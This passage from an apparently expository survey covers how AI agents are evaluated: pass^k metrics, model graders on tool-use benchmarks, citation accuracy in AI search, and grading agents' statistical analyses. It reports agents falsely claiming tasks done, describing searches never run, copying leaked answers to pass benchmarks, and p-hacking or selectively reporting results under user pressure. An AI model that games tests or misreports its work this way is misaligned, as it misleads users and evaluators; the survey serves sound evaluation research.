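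The denominator is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts, and the numerator is the number of those choices that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 attempts and *k* = 4, there are 70 choices and 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Pass@4 for the same results is 1, because there are only two failures and any four attempts must include a success. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

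A benchmark's score is the average of pass^*k* over its tasks, so it depends on how an agent's failures are distributed. Suppose two agents both succeed in 75% of attempts. One always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^4 is 75%. The other has a 75% chance of success on every task, so its pass^4 is about 32%. Developers can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second could fail on any task.

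In 2024, Sierra found that agents built on models such as GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks, and only about 25% when they had to complete each task eight times.

Random errors in the test also accumulate across attempts. If the simulated customer made critical mistakes independently in 12% of retail conversations, and each one made the agent fail, a perfect agent's pass^4 would be 0.88⁴, or about 60%. A wrong reference makes the agent fail that task on every attempt, so it lowers the agent's score by the same share at any *k*.

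### Model graders for answers and traces

In many tool tasks, the user only wants information, so there is no database to compare. Others have so many acceptable results that no single end state can serve as the reference. MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench use model graders for such tasks. Both test agents on tools available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

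MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks and 220 tools. Experts break each correct answer into separate factual claims, 4.7 per task on average. The grader compares each claim with the agent's final answer and gives 1 point if the answer covers the claim fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. The agent passes a task if its average score is at least 0.75. The grader isn't given the trace for this scoring, so an agent can use any valid sequence of tools.

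In one example, a user wants the abstract of a paper about advertising, and the date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. Three campaigns tie for the highest rate. The five claims cover the paper's title, its abstract, the tie, the three dates and the three localities. An agent that overlooks the tie and reports one campaign correctly might get half a point for each of the last three claims, for an average of 0.7, which fails. An agent that gets everything right except the localities, which the user asked for, scores 0.8 and passes.

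Any task with at least four claims can pass with one claim missing or wrong. False statements that are not on the list do not lower the score. The grader is instructed to accept numbers within 5% of the expected value, but to require more precision where the subject calls for it. As with short mathematical answers, a tolerance like this suits estimates better than counts.

Bandi and colleagues scored every response with three model graders. The average pass rate was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. The choice of grader moved individual models' scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth depending on the grader, so a lead of two or three points is not good evidence that one model is better.

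The grader's developers use the trace only after a task fails, when they have a model compare it with a reference trace to find the cause.

 

This diagnosis attributed 36.7% of roughly 6,900 failures to the tool calls themselves, such as malformed arguments or a wrong choice of tool. The other 63.3% had other causes, such as the agent stopping too early or combining correct results wrongly. Call matching would miss many of these failures.

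*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 95 everyday tasks, such as summarizing the news and saving the summary as a PDF. Its grader receives the agent's whole trace, the tool descriptions and a list of key points that a successful attempt must satisfy, so it can check whether the agent called the tool that saves the PDF and whether the call returned an error.

A grader can misjudge an attempt even when it sees the trace. The default grader, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with human annotators on about 80% of attempts by two Claude models. In 45% of the disagreements that Mo and colleagues analysed, the agent wrongly treated the task as finished or acted as if it had information it lacked, and the grader accepted this. Another 30% concerned whether a partial result was complete enough. On Claude Sonnet 4's attempts, a vote among ten model graders agreed with the annotators 77.9% of the time,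 slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 alone (81.1%).

### An audit of four benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four tool-use benchmarks with those of human experts. Three annotators examined the request, tool calls, tool outputs, state changes and final response for 496 tasks, and settled their disagreements by discussion. This took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes a task. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts.

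| Benchmark | Model tested | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| **Total** | | **496** | **92** | **18.5%** |

Each rate comes from a single model's attempts and could differ for a model that makes other kinds of mistakes. The table still shows that both programs and model graders often make errors.

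For its longer tasks, BFCL runs the calls in a simulator and compares the resulting state with the expected one. The auditors looked closely at 50 such tasks. The grader had failed 25 of them, 20 for a mismatch in state. Some of these 20 failures were real, because the agent had left out a required action. Others came from differences in punctuation or in parts of the state unrelated to the request.

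On τ²-bench, eight of the 11 errors were false rejections and three were false acceptances. In one false rejection, a customer asked the agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It made all five expected tool calls, and the database matched the reference. The grader still failed the agent because its response did not contain "1628", a total that included the flights the customer was cancelling. The paper lists this as a retail task, although it concerns flights.

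In one of the false acceptances, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the database was unchanged, as the task expected, and no other check required the return. Evaluators can find such tasks by running an agent that does nothing. Any task it passes needs another check, even if leaving the database alone is the right outcome, because the agent should at least explain why it cannot help.

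Sierra's repairs came before this audit, so they are not a reply to it, and it is unclear whether they corrected the $1,628 reference.

The auditors also ran the 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same set-up. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. They used the scorer from OpenBench, a separate evaluation package, which uses GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and generates new key points for every run. Mo and colleagues used verified key points and a different grader, so the spread does not measure the reliability of their original method. These differences may also help explain why the audit found only 69% agreement with experts, whereas Mo and colleagues found 80%.

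The agent repeated the tasks in every run, so the spread reflects changes in both its behaviour and the grading. If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing in each run, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. Tasks that the agent reliably passes or fails would make it smaller. The observed value was 5.4 points, which suggests that many verdicts changed between runs, or that something affected many tasks at once, such as an unavailable server. To isolate the grader's share, an evaluator could save one set of traces and grade it repeatedly, first with fixed key points and then with new ones.

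### Checking the state first

Vaghasiya and colleagues build a remedy into a new benchmark, Tool-Veritas. After each turn, programs check facts about the state, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains the right event. A model grader then judges only qualities that are hard to check with a program, such as whether the agent communicated clearly. The grader cannot overrule a failed state check, so an agent that confidently says it moved an appointment still fails if the appointment did not move. The benchmark also records whether the agent succeeded at once or only after correcting a failed call.

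Six models attempted 70 tasks each. The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases, or 95.5%. All 19 errors were false rejections. The result is promising, but the researchers were testing their own benchmark. The tasks and most of the models also differed from those in the audit, and the researchers do not present the comparison with the other four benchmarks as controlled.

The evidence on false acceptance is also limited. The experts judged only 55 of the 420 attempts unsuccessful, and 29 of those came from one weak model, Llama 3.1 8B. Even with no false acceptances among those 55 failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

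The false rejections were not spread evenly between the models. The benchmark passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 tasks and GPT-4o mini on 58, a gap of 11 percentage points. The experts passed them on 66 and 64, a gap of 3 points. A benchmark can therefore agree with experts on most tasks and still be far off when comparing two models.

Checks on particular facts can also miss side effects. If the assistant moves the dentist appointment but deletes a lunch, a check that the appointment is now on Friday will pass. Comparing the whole calendar with a reference would catch the deletion, but it might reject a harmless difference in the wording of a note. An evaluator can avoid both errors by listing the fields that the task may change, checking their required values, and requiring everything else to stay the same.

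## Checking the use of a search engine

A web search leaves no end state to inspect, so the evaluator must work from the answer, its citations and, if available, the trace. The evaluator checks, in order, whether the question needed a search, whether the queries suited the question, whether the sources were reliable and current, whether each cited page supports the statement attached to it, and whether the final answer is right.

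A traveler asks when Sunday's last ferry to an island leaves and whether she can bring a bicycle. The assistant should look this up because timetables change, but it wouldn't need a search to convert the length of the crossing from miles to kilometers. A query that leaves out the season may bring up the winter timetable, and even a good query may return last year's page. If the assistant relies on an outdated page, the traveler could miss her ferry even though the answer cites the page accurately.

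The evaluator needs the trace to judge the queries. The citations aren't enough, because assistants also visit pages that they don't cite (*From Prompt to Recommendation*, 2026). A grader can read the queries or, if the evaluator knows which pages contain the answer, test whether any search returned one. Some responses also describe searches that never happened, so the evaluator needs to check for that separately.

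### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Both describe the response, whereas a grader's recall and precision describe the grader's verdicts. Suppose the answer about the ferry contains five statements and six citations.

| Statement | Cited page and what it contains | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
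|---|---|---|---|
| The last ferry on Sunday leaves at 6:30 pm | Timetable: the same time | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The ferry carries bicycles | Operator's FAQ: the same | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| An adult ticket costs $12 and a bicycle ticket $5 | Fares page: $12 for adults. Cycling club's page: $5 for bicycles | Yes, by the two pages together | 2 of 2 |
| Cyclists must book a day ahead | Operator's FAQ: recommends booking | No | 0 of 1 |
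| The crossing takes 40 minutes | Harbor's parking page: nothing about the crossing | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/5, or 0.6, and precision is 4/6, or about 0.67.

The last column follows the rule in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), where a citation counts if the statement is fully supported and the cited page provides at least part of that support. Both citations for the fares count, although neither page gives both prices. If each page had to support the whole statement alone, precision would fall to 2/6, or 0.33. The grading prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts any page that supports some key points of the statement. Under that rule, the FAQ in the fourth row would also count, and precision would rise to 5/6, or 0.83. Precision figures from different papers can be compared only if the papers use the same rule.

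Recall depends on which statements need a citation. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) exempts transitions and common knowledge, such as the fact that humans can walk but cannot fly. A factual claim with no citation should count as unsupported, as it does in *DEEPRUBRIC*. Otherwise an assistant could improve its score by deleting weak citations. Without its last two citations, the ferry answer would have a precision of 1, and also a recall of 1 if the evaluator ignored uncited claims.

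### Source quality

An answer can be false even when its citations fully support it. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a page that ranked him first in a hot-dog-eating championship he had made up. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists a day later and mentioned his victory. A response that states he won and links to his page has a citation recall and precision of 1. To catch the error, a grader needs a reference answer or an independent source.

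Even a reliable publisher can have unsuitable pages. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, describes how Google's Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk by presenting lines from a satirical Radio France segment as fact. A grader that rates whole websites would have approved the source.

Website ratings and page ratings can give different results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1 for whole domains, those cited in the summaries averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, scored individual health pages for features such as credentialed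 authors and disclosed funding. Pages cited in AI Overviews did slightly worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six criteria. The two studies used different questions, comparison pages and measures, so both findings may be right. Neither kind of score tests whether a page's claims are true, and in the health study the page scores had almost no correlation with medical accuracy.

Other audits look for specific kinds of weak source. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 queries to four AI search engines and classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) notes that this figure relies on one detector and leaves out the 27% of links that the researchers could not read as text. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on an audit by NewsGuard, which sells ratings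 of news sites. In that audit, 48.2% of 168 chatbot answers about elections cited partisan sites made to look like local news, and only one answer mentioned a site's partisanship.

Chatbots can also resist bad sources. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda, and the chatbots were better at spotting it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

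### Judging whether a page supports a statement

A grader splits the answer into statements, fetches the cited pages and compares each statement with them. Three 2026 studies checked model graders against people and reported kappa, a form of the agreement statistic used earlier for proof marks.

| Study | Model grader | Sample | Agreement between people | Agreement of grader with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
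| Xu and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 100 claims, five labels | Kappa 0.94 | 98% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | HallOumi, an open classifier | 100 statements, two labels | Not given | 81% (kappa 0.61) |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 50 sentences, six labels | Kappa 0.71 | 76% (kappa 0.62) |

The last row comes from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), where graders also had to identify the type of error, which is harder than deciding whether a page supports a claim. In the first row, people relabeled the model's verdicts using the references that the model had matched to each claim, which may have made agreement easier. Grok was too generous in both of its errors, while HallOumi was too strict in 16 of its 19 disagreements with people.

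Partial support causes many disagreements. Xu and colleagues label a claim "vague" if the pages support it only in broader terms. One AI Overview gave 10:30 pm as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars, but the pages gave only the date, the start time, the previous year's end time and the ceremony's usual length. They count such claims as supported. Counting them as unsupported would raise the share of unsupported claims from 11.0% to 15.4%.

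Sometimes a statement is supported only by two pages together, like the one about ferry fares. A grader that tests each page separately will reject both citations, so it should read all the pages cited for a statement together. Pages can also contradict each other. An AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. One of the three cited pages gave no date, one was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. A grader could find a sentence that supports 1987, but could not establish the date from the three pages together.

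A page may change or disappear before the evaluator reads it. Saving a dated copy when the assistant answers avoids this problem. The EBU and BBC told their journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. If a paywall or a block on automated visitors makes a page unreadable, the fair verdict is "unknown". Agnoli and colleagues set aside 10.9% of all statements, mostly for this reason.

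### Citation accuracy in deployed assistants

A 2023 audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of generated sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Three studies from 2026 measured how well citations supported the claims in Google's AI Overviews, and their results were very different.

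| Study | Questions | Claims or statements checked | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, March–April | Trending searches, half of them about sports | 98,020 | 89.0% |
| Webb, early 2026 | SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions | 4,876 | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September | Health questions, often long | 12,175 | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

Differences in grading explain part of the spread. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, used only the passages that Google's links highlight, so support elsewhere on a page did not count. Oumi, the company behind that study, sells tools for building graders and used its own. Agnoli and colleagues corrected their rate for HallOumi's strictness, but they hand-checked only 100 statements, so the corrected rate could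 be anywhere from 45% to 69%. Their questions were also harder, and their rate leaves out 4,996 factual statements with no citation. Counting those as unsupported would lower the uncorrected rate from 47% to 33%.

Support and correctness can move in opposite directions. About 91% of the 1,609 overviews in Webb's study answered the question correctly, but only 39% were correct and had every claim supported. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare before and after Google upgraded the underlying model, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Agnoli and colleagues found no correlation between support and medical accuracy. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with citations. The model may have answered from memory and added citations afterwards, but the study cannot confirm this.

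The EBU and BBC study covers whole answers instead of single claims. In May and June 2025, broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each of Copilot's and Perplexity's.

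Gemini's rate is high partly because 42% of its answers had no direct links, which counted as a significant problem. It also often credited a broadcaster without linking to the broadcaster's content. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have encouraged this. The journalists were also judging how the assistants treated their employers' work. All four products have changed since then, so the study is better evidence about kinds of error than about current error rates. A simple relevance check would miss one kind of error. For example, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

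### Citation accuracy in research agents

A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three checks on each citation: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether the page supports the facts in the statement that cites it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the factual check. An evaluator who checks only links and topics will miss most of the errors.

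Citations scored worse when the models could search more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate on the factual check dropped from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts when they combine many sources. The grading could also explain part of the drop. It checks each statement against one page at a time, so it fails a true sentence that needs two pages, and reports based on more pages may contain more such sentences. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the model meant it only for the last one.

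Hirsch and colleagues traced errors to the stage that introduced them. Research agents often use one model to summarize pages, another to write notes and a third, the orchestrator, to assemble the report. The grader compares each stage's output with its input to distinguish made-up claims from true ones that lost their citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of these were made-up claims, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it original excerpts instead of rewritten notes raised citation recall by 5%. The tests used only 20 research questions, so the exact shares are uncertain.

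### Short answers and research reports

BrowseComp, a benchmark from OpenAI, avoids the difficulty of grading long reports. Its 1,266 questions are hard to research but have short answers that are easy to check, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). A model grader compares the agent's answer with the answer key, much as in mathematics. Published scores may not be comparable, however. *AgentFugue* (2026) used the official grading method on a random sample of 200 questions, while *BrowseMaster* (2025) used a different grader on its own sample of 200. A score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

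A correct short answer does not show that the agent cited good sources or can cover a subject. The WideSearch benchmark tests coverage by asking agents to collect many facts, for example to fill in a table. Research-report benchmarks also test writing and citations. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) grades the overall quality of reports written for 100 queries and separately checks their claims against their sources. The paper warns that the quality score may penalize long reports regardless of their merit.

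A report can also describe its sources accurately but cite the wrong pages. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) therefore scores an agent on two measures and multiplies them. The first is the share of cited claims that their sources support, and the second is the share of the necessary evidence that the agent cites. Showing a small model more of each source raised the first measure from 0.45 to 0.58, but the combined score stayed near 0.22 because the agent still cited only about 40% of the necessary evidence. The paper calls the second measure "citation recall", which usually means something else, so evaluators should check each paper's definition before comparing scores.

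### The live web and fixed collections

Agents searching the live web face the same outdated pages, spam and paywalls as users. But search results change, so two models tested in different weeks may see different evidence. Even repeating a query can produce different citations, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that citation studies usually treat a single run as reliable. Evaluators should run each query several times and save the results.

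A fixed collection gives every model the same pages to search. If the evaluator has marked the pages that contain the answer, a program can also check whether a model that answered wrongly failed to find the right page or found it and misread it. BrowseComp-Plus works this way, but its collection is fairly small, which makes the right page easier to find. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) introduces BrowseComp-Wikipedia, whose collection has tens of millions of pages. Evaluators cannot use a fixed collection to test models on questions about today's news.

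Answers to live tests also leak. BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs, so an agent that searches for the text of a question may find the answer key. It would then pass without doing the research, like the coding agents that copied fixes from GitHub. Evaluators can block pages that contain the benchmark's questions and search the traces for any that the block missed.

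A fixed collection keeps pages with leaked answers out of the search results, but a model may have memorized the answers in training. BrowseComp-Wikipedia therefore requires the agent to retrieve the page that supports the answer, so a correct answer from memory fails. This rule can also reject an agent that found the answer on another valid page, so the evaluator needs to list every page that supports the answer.

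## Checking the use of statistical tools

Statistical software will run almost any test on any columns of numbers, so code that finishes without an error can still perform the wrong analysis. Suppose five people take a typing test before and after a course, and an assistant must determine whether their speed changed. The table gives their speeds in words per minute.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eva |
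|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| After | 12 | 21 | 33 | 42 | 52 |
| Change | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The average rises by 2 words per minute. A t-test divides this difference by an estimate of how much it would vary by chance. Because the same people took both tests, the right version is the paired t-test, which uses the five changes. Their standard deviation is 0.71, so

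*t* = 2 / (0.71 / √5) ≈ 6.3.

The p-value is about 0.003. This means that if the true average change were zero, a result at least this extreme would occur about 3 times in 1,000. An unpaired t-test instead treats the scores as if they came from ten different people. It uses the variances of the two rows of scores, 250 and 255.5, which are large because some people type much faster than others:

*t* = 2 / √(250/5 + 255.5/5) ≈ 0.2.

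The p-value is now about 0.85. At the usual 5% threshold, the change is significant in the paired test but not in the unpaired test. In Python's SciPy library, the two calls are `ttest_rel(after, before)` and `ttest_ind(after, before)`, and both run without errors.

A grader has to know how the researchers collected the data to tell which test is right, because the ten numbers alone don't show it. If the numbers came from ten different people, the paired test would be wrong, because its result would depend on the arbitrary order of the scores.

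### The checks in order

| Check | A possible mistake in the typing example |
|---|---|
| Question and quantity to be estimated | The user wants the average of the five percentage gains (8.8%), but the assistant reports the rise in the average speed (6.7%) |
| Data cleaning | The assistant deletes a missing score and moves the others up, which pairs scores from different people |
| Choice of method | It runs the unpaired test |
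| Assumptions | It overlooks that one person took the course twice and appears in two columns |
| Code | It subtracts in the wrong order and reports a fall in speed |
| Reading of the output | It takes *p* = 0.003 to mean a 0.3% chance that the speeds did not really change |
| Wording of the conclusion | It says the course caused the gain, although nobody took the test twice without the course |
| Other analyses | It tested 19 other outcomes and mentions only typing speed |

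A program can rerun the code and compare the reported numbers with the logs. The other checks usually need someone who understands the study.

Sometimes an agent checks an assumption correctly and then ignores the result. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 tasks from industrial quality control. In one kind of task, the agent must confirm that a measuring device is accurate enough before analyzing its measurements. Each case where the check fails has a matching case where it passes, so an agent that always stops cannot score well. Thirteen recent models made the right decision 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% when it failed. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly reported that the check had failed, then ran the analysis anyway.

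The 19% is based on traces, where a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. When experts read a sample of the reports, they estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence after 47% of the failed checks. The experts' estimate is the better guide to how often a reader would be misled, although the sample was small and the rate could be from 31% to 61%. Telling agents they were allowed to stop helped some of them. The top-ranked agent's accuracy on failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on passed checks fell from 82% to 67%.

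### One finding from many tests

When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0025, so the typing result, with a p-value of 0.0032, is no longer significant. A grader therefore can't interpret a p-value without knowing how many tests the assistant ran.

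In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in a dataset about 100 people. It tested all pairs of variables and reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (*p* = 0.019). A dataset with ten variables has 45 pairs, and about two would be significant by chance. Claude Code did mention that it had searched all the pairs, which at least warns the reader.

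P-hacking means trying analyses until one is significant and then reporting only that one. In a test item from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor tells the model to report the one significant result out of 12 experiments (*p* = 0.031) and suppress the rest. A good response points out that the corrected significance threshold is 0.0042 and that all 12 experiments belong in the paper. The item tests whether a model recognizes p-hacking when someone describes it, which is easier than avoiding it in its own work.

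Researchers try to prevent p-hacking by preregistering an analysis plan before they see the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the case of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, which had to retract 18 papers after investigators found that it had reanalyzed data until significant effects appeared. Evaluators can also ask an agent for a plan and compare it with the trace. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code ran about 2.6 times as many statistical models as its plans implied, compared with 1.8 times for human teams. Extra analyses are legitimate if the report discloses them.

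### Several defensible analyses

Honest analysts can also disagree. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams analyzed the same soccer dataset to find out whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. A grader using one team's result as the answer key would have rejected many reasonable analyses.

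AI analysts disagree in the same way. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a large stock fund and asked, among other things, whether daily trading volume had changed. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose about 6% a year, while the 60 that counted shares found that it fell about 5% a year. Both answers can be right because the share price rose. The agents agreed much more closely about the bid-ask spread, a measure of trading costs that the instructions defined precisely.

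The choice of method also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, every Opus 4.6 agent used a variance ratio, while 87% of the Sonnet 4.6 agents used autocorrelation. An answer key that one model helped to write could therefore favor that model. Agreement among agents also doesn't prove that a method is correct. After reading five highly rated reports, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which Gao and Xiao attribute to imitation.

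Defining the quantity in advance doesn't remove all the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues defined it for three datasets, including the football one, and ran AI analysts about 5,000 times. On a question about television news and political views, even the runs that passed an audit gave estimates ranging from negative to positive. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that results can differ even between runs of the same model with the same settings.

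### Pressure to find a result

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to report it under pressure. A model that chooses the right test for a neutral request may still search for a significant result when the user wants one.

Bertran and colleagues varied the instructions, from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. Only calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference. A model grader that read the full transcripts rejected 57% of the runs under the strongest pressure and 23% under neutral instructions. Removing the rejected runs closed only part of the gap.

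Pressure can change a model's conclusion with little change to its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex analyze survey data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. When they told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates barely changed. It had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. A grader that checked only the estimates would have missed the change in conclusions.

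Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied the same question in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* and found that a stated belief was enough to change the agents' estimates. They gave some agents a pro-immigration view and others an anti-immigration view, and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained in data shuffled to remove any real relationship.

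Alizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that a stated anti-immigration view did not shift their agents' overall estimates or verdicts. They used newer models, but the task probably mattered too. In Miao and colleagues' study, the groups barely differed in the first round, but the gap grew as they tried more analyses and widened further when they had to pick one result out of 100.

The final reports gave little sign of this selection. Across four research questions, 86% of the analyses passed a review by another model, and 31 of 40 sampled analyses passed review by a majority of human experts. These reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis. A grader needs the trace to find out what the agent tried and left out.

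### Four ways to grade an analysis

| Method | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numerical answer | Whether the agent got the expected result | Rejects other defensible analyses unless the question fixes the method |
| Rubric of acceptable decisions | Whether experts accept each choice | The list may leave out valid or important choices |
| Reproduction of a published result | Whether the agent can recover the published numbers | The paper may contain errors or omit details |
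| Rerunning under alternative choices | How much the conclusion depends on the analyst | Someone must decide which alternatives are reasonable |

**Exact answers.** DABstep, a benchmark from the payments company Adyen and Hugging Face, has about 450 questions on payments data, each with one correct answer. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) describes a grading program that standardizes the format of answers and compares numbers within a small tolerance. The 378 hard questions are variants of 23 core questions, so a mistake in one core question could affect about 16 items. The best model in early 2025 answered 14.55% of the hard questions correctly, but that result is too old to describe current models. According to Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, the validated ranking is closed to new entries ahead of a second version.

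A model can also give the right answer without analyzing the data. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) withheld the data files from models on three benchmarks. Performance fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. The researchers then removed every question that at least three of five models could answer without the files.

**Rubrics.** *BLADE* (2024) evaluates the many decisions in an open-ended analysis, which a score for the final result alone would miss. Those decisions are hard to list in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses did not fit a fixed list of choices, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. An expert should therefore review any choice that the rubric doesn't cover.

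**Reproduction.** *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers. Agents receive the original data and code, so the benchmark tests their ability to carry out an analysis rather than choose one. Giving them the paper as well helped modestly but biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with 48 papers, giving agents only the data and a description of the methods. A program compared each cell of the resulting tables with the original, and a further step traced the cause of any mismatch.

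Such mismatches sometimes come from the paper rather than the agent. In their study of immigration and social policy, Alizadeh and colleagues also asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 published coefficients. Both agents matched the published numbers when they had the original code. When they had only the methods description, they almost never matched them exactly, but Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%. The paper being reproduced had not explained, for example, how to treat the value 999,996, which stood for a missing income. It also contained a misprint that overstated the significance of one coefficient.

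*BixBench3* (2026) extends reproduction to whole studies in computational biology. An agent receives the raw data, a research objective and guidance on methods from the published paper. The benchmark covers 20 studies and grades 138 outputs.

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If 30 of 1,000 alternative analyses produce such a claim, the m-value is 0.03. They estimate it by having AI agents run many analyses, which cost about $1.68 per agent in their experiments. In the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5% of the alternatives. A low m-value is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove an analysis wrong, since an expert may have found a better method than the agents did. The agents may also share blind spots.

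### Errors in the answer keys

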